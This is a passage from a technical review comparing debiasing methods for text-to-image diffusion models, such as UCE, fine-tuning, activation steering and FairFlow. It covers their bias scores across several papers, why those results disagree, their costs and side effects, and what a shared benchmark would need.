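| Concept Algebra | 0.47 | 74/26 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.23 | 62/38 | 0.77 | 0.39 |

Fine-tuning's lead is too large to be chance. For most methods, scores vary between occupations with a standard deviation of about 0.3, so an average over 50 occupations is uncertain by about 0.04. UCE and the ethical intervention are only 0.03 apart, so the difference between them could be chance. Fine-tuning's lead is even clearer for race, where it lowered bias from 0.42 to 0.12, while debiasVL, UCE and the ethical intervention all left it at 0.37 or higher.

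UCE and Concept Algebra kept the pictures closest to the originals, but that is partly because they changed fewer people.

The conditions also favoured fine-tuning, because Shen and colleagues had trained the model on 1,000 occupations using the same sentence they used for testing, "a photo of the face of a {occupation}, a person". On 40 freely worded captions, fine-tuning had a smaller lead, scoring 0.32 against 0.51 for both UCE and the ethical intervention.

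The result for debiasVL depends even more on the set-up. In a supplementary test, Shen and colleagues tried it on two versions of Stable Diffusion, with two prompt wordings and two lists of training occupations. Gender bias fell in four of the eight combinations and rose in the other four. The bias scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.99, and the main table uses a combination that scored 0.98. The 0.38, which would have put debiasVL second in the table, also came from Stable Diffusion 1.5, with the shorter prompt "A photo of a {occupation}."

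### Why UCE scores 0.22 in one test and 0.59 in another

Gandikota and colleagues report that UCE lowered gender bias from 0.67 to 0.22. Shen and colleagues report that it lowered bias only from 0.67 to 0.59. The two papers use different bias scores, but both scores give the same value when there are two groups and the target is an equal split, so the choice of score can't explain the difference in results.

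Concept Algebra scored 0.43 in Gandikota and colleagues' test and 0.47 in Shen and colleagues'. If the second test were harder, or its classifier stricter, Concept Algebra should have done much worse there, as UCE did. UCE's worse result is therefore more likely to be due to something specific to UCE, such as its list of edited professions.

Gandikota and colleagues tested UCE on the professions they had edited. Shen and colleagues edited 37 professions from that paper, then tested a largely different list of 50, including violinist, geologist and fence erector. A closed-form edit affects an unedited profession only to the extent that its text vector overlaps with those of the edited ones, so most of the effect should disappear on the new list.

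The difference in prompt wording may have widened the gap. Shen and colleagues made the edits with "{occupation}" and "a photo of a {occupation}", but the test prompt ends in "a person". Because CLIP processes text from left to right, the vectors for those last words also carry information about the occupation, and the edit doesn't target them.

The choice of classifier probably matters less. Gandikota and colleagues used CLIP both to tune the edit and to score the result, which would hide any consistent error in CLIP's labels, while Shen and colleagues scored the faces with a classifier they had trained separately. But CLIP labels gender correctly more than 95% of the time, so its errors can't account for most of the difference.

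UCE does even worse in a third test. Gaintseva and colleagues measured eight professions on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and their figures convert to a gender bias of 0.81 before UCE and 0.80 after it. Gandikota and colleagues also report results for some of these professions, so the choice of professions is less likely to explain the difference here. For librarians, bias fell from 0.86 to 0.07 in Gandikota and colleagues' results, but only from 0.61 to 0.41 in Gaintseva and colleagues' converted figures. For teachers, it fell from 0.42 to 0.06 in the former and rose from 0.56 to 0.69 in the latter.

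Something probably went wrong in this third run. On everyday captions, the edited model's score for how well pictures match prompts fell 31%, from 26.42 to 18.10. Gandikota and colleagues saw a loss that large only after erasing about 500 artists from one model. Because the edit damaged the generator so badly, this run is poor evidence of what UCE does when it works.

For an operator, 0.22 is a reasonable estimate for a fixed list of professions in short prompts, and 0.59 for occupations outside the list.

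### Gender, age and race on four occupations

*Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* compares DiffLens with four other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using images of doctors, firefighters, nurses and receptionists. Zaleska and colleagues later added ICM to the comparison and took the other rows from that paper. The table gives FD, with FID in brackets. Latent Editing is an earlier method that scales a learned vector at the U-Net bottleneck. The "bottleneck vectors" are those of Hang Li, Chengzhi Shen and colleagues.

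| Method | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.564 (120) | 0.752 (120) | 0.558 (120) |
| Latent Editing | 0.408 (166) | 0.682 (201) | 0.524 (153) |
| Balancing Act | 0.222 (152) | 0.506 (148) | 0.544 (127) |
| Bottleneck vectors | 0.305 (129) | 0.052 (114) | 0.175 (128) |
| Fine-tuning | 0.050 (161) | 0.746 (161) | 0.198 (161) |
| DiffLens | 0.046 (113) | 0.049 (99) | 0.401 (120) |
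| ICM steering | 0.087 (122) | 0.133 (115) | 0.266 (117) |

The ranking changes with the attribute. On gender, DiffLens and fine-tuning are practically tied at a split of about 53/47, and ICM is close behind at about 56/44. DiffLens and the bottleneck vectors lead on age. The bottleneck vectors and fine-tuning do best on race, with DiffLens well behind. An operator who wants to correct all three attributes might compare each method's worst result, which is 0.266 for ICM, 0.305 for the bottleneck vectors and 0.401 for DiffLens. Debias Anything, which d'Audiffret and colleagues tested on the same occupations, has a worst result of 0.206.

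The fine-tuned model has the same FID and CLIP scores in all three columns, so the columns describe one model. The appendix confirms that Shen and colleagues had released this model but doesn't specify the version. If they trained it only on gender and race, the small change in the age figure, from 0.752 to 0.746, is no surprise. If it was the version trained on age, its target was for 75% of people to be under about 40, whereas this test's target is equal shares of people under 20, from 20 to 59, and 60 or over. Either way, the age figure doesn't support the paper's conclusion that fine-tuning does poorly on age.

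The FID figures are also hard to interpret, because they partly reflect how closely the generated images match the mix of ages and races in the reference set of portraits. On age, FID improved for all three methods that made the groups much more equal and worsened for the two steering and guidance methods that did not. Some of that improvement may come from an age mix closer to the portraits' rather than from better pictures. The fine-tuned model's rise in FID from 120 to 161 is harder to explain by a change in racial mix, because the bottleneck vectors balanced race slightly better with an FID of 128.

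Four occupations is a very small sample, and some methods may have had an advantage on them. None of the four is on Shen and colleagues' list of test occupations, so all four may have been among the 1,000 used for training. The test prompt, "a face of an {occupation}", also resembles the sentence used in that training. DiffLens trained its autoencoder on face pictures of occupations from the same published pool as nurse and receptionist.

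Settings also affect results within a single paper. Zaleska and colleagues chose a different steering strength for each attribute. ICM's FD for age is 0.133 in their main comparison, but steering after self-attention scores 0.273 in a later table.

### Professions that lean male and professions that lean female

Gaintseva and colleagues give the share of the rarer gender for each of their eight professions, so readers can see where each method fails. The table gives that share's average distance from 50%, in percentage points. CEO, doctor, pilot and technician lean male, while fashion designer, librarian, teacher and nurse lean female.

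| Method | Lean male | Lean female | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 43 | 37 | 40 |
| UCE | 42 | 38 | 40 |
| Fine-tuning | 30 | 23 | 26 |
| Bottleneck vectors | 7 | 42 | 24 |
| Fair Diffusion | 9 | 25 | 17 |
| Weak guidance | 18 | 15 | 16 |
| EquiSteer | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Fine-tuning and the bottleneck vectors look about equally good on average, but their effects differ. The bottleneck vectors nearly balanced the male-leaning professions but made the female-leaning ones slightly more unbalanced. For example, the share of men among pictured teachers fell from 22% to 8%. The vectors seem to push pictures towards women more strongly than towards men, which fits the earlier finding that a model steered this way often drew women when the prompt asked for a man.

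Fine-tuning did much worse here than in the other two tests. Its 26 points correspond to a gender bias of 0.53, compared with 0.23 in Shen and colleagues' own test and 0.07 on the four occupations above. The prompts' wording is a likely reason, since the other two tests used prompts about a face, like those in training, while Gaintseva and colleagues used "A photo of a {profession}".

EquiSteer's lead also may not hold. In a supplementary run with smaller samples, an average distance of 25 points remained, which would place EquiSteer between the bottleneck vectors and fine-tuning.

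### The same methods on newer generators

Chen and colleagues tested FairFlow and four other methods on FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. One of those four methods, BiasNeuron, locates neurons linked to bias and retrains them. The table gives the fairness scores. A balanced generator would average about 0.69 for gender in this test.

| Method | FLUX.1-dev: gender | Race | Both | Stable Diffusion 3: gender | Race | Both |
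|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.084 | 0.164 | 0.135 | 0.113 | 0.176 | 0.156 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.244 | 0.464 | 0.323 | 0.648 | 0.468 | 0.452 |
| Weak guidance | 0.486 | 0.254 | 0.286 | 0.300 | 0.174 | 0.508 |
| FairImagen | 0.236 | 0.224 | 0.210 | 0.173 | 0.218 | 0.174 |
| BiasNeuron | 0.276 | 0.245 | 0.222 | 0.128 | 0.160 | 0.124 |
| FairFlow | 0.600 | 0.489 | 0.556 | 0.597 | 0.656 | 0.494 |

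FairFlow did best in four of the six columns. Fair Diffusion beat it on gender in Stable Diffusion 3, but MUSIQ, an automatic quality score, fell from 0.749 to 0.484, and the match between picture and prompt fell from 0.707 to 0.583. On FLUX.1-dev, Fair Diffusion left quality intact but was much less effective on gender.

Published results for FairImagen differ, as they do for UCE. FairImagen's developers, Fu and colleagues, reported that it raised the gender score on Stable Diffusion 3 from 0.167 to 0.560. Chen and colleagues followed the same published evaluation set-up, with 100 test occupations, but measured a rise from 0.113 to 0.173. They generated six pictures per prompt instead of twelve, which can't account for such a large difference. Different settings are a plausible cause, because FairImagen's results depend on the number of directions kept and the strength of the noise.

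### A simple rival that most of the tests leave out

None of these tables includes the simplest alternative, a program that picks "male" or "female" at random and adds the word to the prompt. The only prompting method in Shen and colleagues' test is the ethical intervention, which doesn't specify a particular group.

In Gaintseva and colleagues' results, Stable Diffusion 1.5 draws the requested gender almost every time when a prompt names one. Choosing the named gender at random, with even odds, should therefore bring all eight professions very close to 50%. With 1,000 pictures per profession, the average distance from 50% would be little more than one percentage point, mostly from chance, compared with five for EquiSteer.

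In Fu and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 3, separate prompts for each group beat FairImagen on both gender and race. Steering may sometimes do better than those prompts. FairFlow scored 0.656 for race, compared with 0.444 for the prompts, although the figures come from different teams.

A method that works inside the generator therefore needs some advantage besides balance. It might preserve more of the original picture, or avoid new stereotypes, such as the blonde civil engineers, that can appear when a prompt states an attribute. Testing this would require running both approaches on the same prompts and seeds.

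### Access, cost and side effects

Bias scores leave out much of what an operator needs to know. The entries in the next table are deduced from how the methods work, not measured.

| Family | Access needed | Control over shares | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with quotas | The prompt | Exact for the prompts, though pictures may not match | Stop rewriting |
| Text embedding | A pipeline that accepts embeddings | Good when the program adds a group signal, poor with projection alone | Skip the step |
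| Activation steering | The network's activations | Through how often the program draws each vector | Skip the step |
| Guidance | Every denoising step | Through the target or the odds of each direction | Skip the step |
| Closed-form edit | The weights | By trial and error for each profession | Restore the old matrices |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, plus hardware for training | Through the target in the loss | Detach the LoRA file, or restore the old weights after a merge |

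The table below gives measured results, except for entries with an asterisk, which follow from the design. The times come from different hardware and generators. The last column gives CMMD, which Gaintseva and colleagues measured on everyday captions with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Lower is better, and the unmodified model scores 0.532.

| Family | Preparation | Extra time per picture | Prompts that state a gender | Everyday captions |
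|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with quotas | Almost none* | Up to 0.5 seconds per new prompt | Unchanged if the program recognises them* | Unchanged if the program skips them* |
| Text embedding | A calculation from sample prompts* | 0.17 seconds (weak guidance), 3.2 seconds (FairImagen) | Followed at least 90% of the time (weak guidance) | 0.509 (weak guidance) |
| Activation steering | 14 minutes to fit probes, plus sample pictures (ICM) | 0.06 seconds (FairFlow) | Followed 99% of the time (EquiSteer) | 0.519 (EquiSteer), 0.900 (bottleneck vectors) |
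| Guidance | 8 minutes (Balancing Act) to 17 hours (Debias Anything) | 6 seconds (Fair Diffusion), 34 seconds (TES) | At risk unless the program skips them* | 0.586 (Fair Diffusion) |
| Closed-form edit | Under a minute, plus test pictures (UCE) | None* | 88% for men, 99.7% for women (TIME) | 1.240 (UCE, doubtful run) |
| Fine-tuning | 48 hours on eight A100 GPUs | None* | No men in a small test with "woman" | 0.783 |

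The two steering results in the last column differ widely, so a method's family alone is a poor guide to its side effects. EquiSteer barely changed the score, while the bottleneck vectors worsened it more than fine-tuning did.

Fine-tuning's side effects also show in individual pictures. Shen and colleagues ran their corrected model on 19 prompts written by real users, few of them about occupations. Most pictures stayed close to the originals, but some cartoons became noisier, one face had an unnatural texture, and the model seemed worse at drawing Snoop Dogg. This is only a rough check, because the lead author judged the pictures by eye. When asked for a painting of a "woman", the corrected model still drew women, and more of them were Asian, but not more were Black or Indian.

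Which method takes the least computing time depends on how many pictures a service makes. On Stable Diffusion 3, Chen and colleagues measured 6 extra seconds per picture for Fair Diffusion and 0.056 for FairFlow. For a million pictures, that is about 1,670 hours of computing against 16. The 384 GPU-hours of fine-tuning equal Fair Diffusion's extra time on about 230,000 pictures, ignoring the difference in hardware. A busy service that fine-tuned its model instead of using Fair Diffusion could therefore quickly make up the training time, but a newsroom that makes a few hundred pictures never would.

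### Three cases

A user of a closed service can change only the prompt. The evidence favours naming a group in each prompt and setting a quota for each small batch. A general appeal to fairness is a weak substitute, since it moved the average split only from 84/16 to 78/22 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The user should also count the people in the finished pictures, because the service may rewrite the prompt again or be unable to draw some groups.

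A company that runs an open model has more options. It makes sense to start with random attributes or quotas in the prompt, which take few resources and are easy to switch off, and to use the results as a baseline. If the added words change clothing or backgrounds too much, activation steering is the next method to try. EquiSteer suits generators with separate cross-attention layers, and FairFlow has been tested on FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. FairFlow doesn't detect prompts that already state a gender or race, so the company would need to add its own check. Guidance is harder to justify at scale because it slows generation.

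A developer who releases weights can't rely on a correction that runs in the surrounding program, because users may run the model without it, so the remaining options are fine-tuning and closed-form edits. The evidence for fine-tuning is stronger on occupations outside a fixed list, but the training prompts should be much more varied than a single sentence about faces. The developer also chooses one target for users in every country. Releasing the correction as a separate LoRA file would let users choose another target, but it would also let them leave the correction out. The developer should measure demographic shares at several guidance scales, and again after any later tuning for quality.

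### What a shared test would need

The disagreements over UCE, fine-tuning and FairImagen suggest several requirements for a shared benchmark. It should include occupations and wordings that no method used in preparation, and report results on these separately from results on familiar ones. Every team should use the same number of images and the same classifier, which should have known error rates and not be used to tune any method. Results for each occupation would show which methods work in only one direction. The benchmark also needs a pass mark, which none of the comparisons above has.

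The comparisons also leave out the newest generators. Most use early versions of Stable Diffusion, and the two models Chen and colleagues tested date from 2024. None includes FLUX.2, although Kim, Kim and colleagues found it more skewed than Stable Diffusion 1.5.

All six papers behind these comparisons treat gender as male or female. Shen and colleagues cite the lack of public datasets and the difficulty of representing non-binary people visually. Gandikota and colleagues warn that editing for supposedly non-binary features could introduce new stereotypes. Fixed racial groups likewise leave out people of mixed race.

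Disability has received little attention. Gaintseva and colleagues checked whether EquiSteer's gate can recognise prompts that mention disability, religion or socio-economic status. This check doesn't show whether steering can change how often disabled people appear or whether the pictures would be respectful.

Most prompts in these comparisons name an occupation. Shen and colleagues also tested their method on prompts about sports and general descriptions of people, but didn't compare it with rival methods there. They say their method can't address some biases, and give the example that the prompt "appetizing food" may produce mostly Western dishes. Such a picture has no face to classify, and there is no obvious list of groups to balance.

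The comparisons treat the methods as alternatives, but an operator could combine them. Fine-tuning might remove enough of the bias that a weak steering vector could correct what remains, with less damage to the image than a stronger vector would cause. The two corrections might also interfere with each other, because a vector calibrated on the original model could be too strong or point in the wrong direction after fine-tuning.
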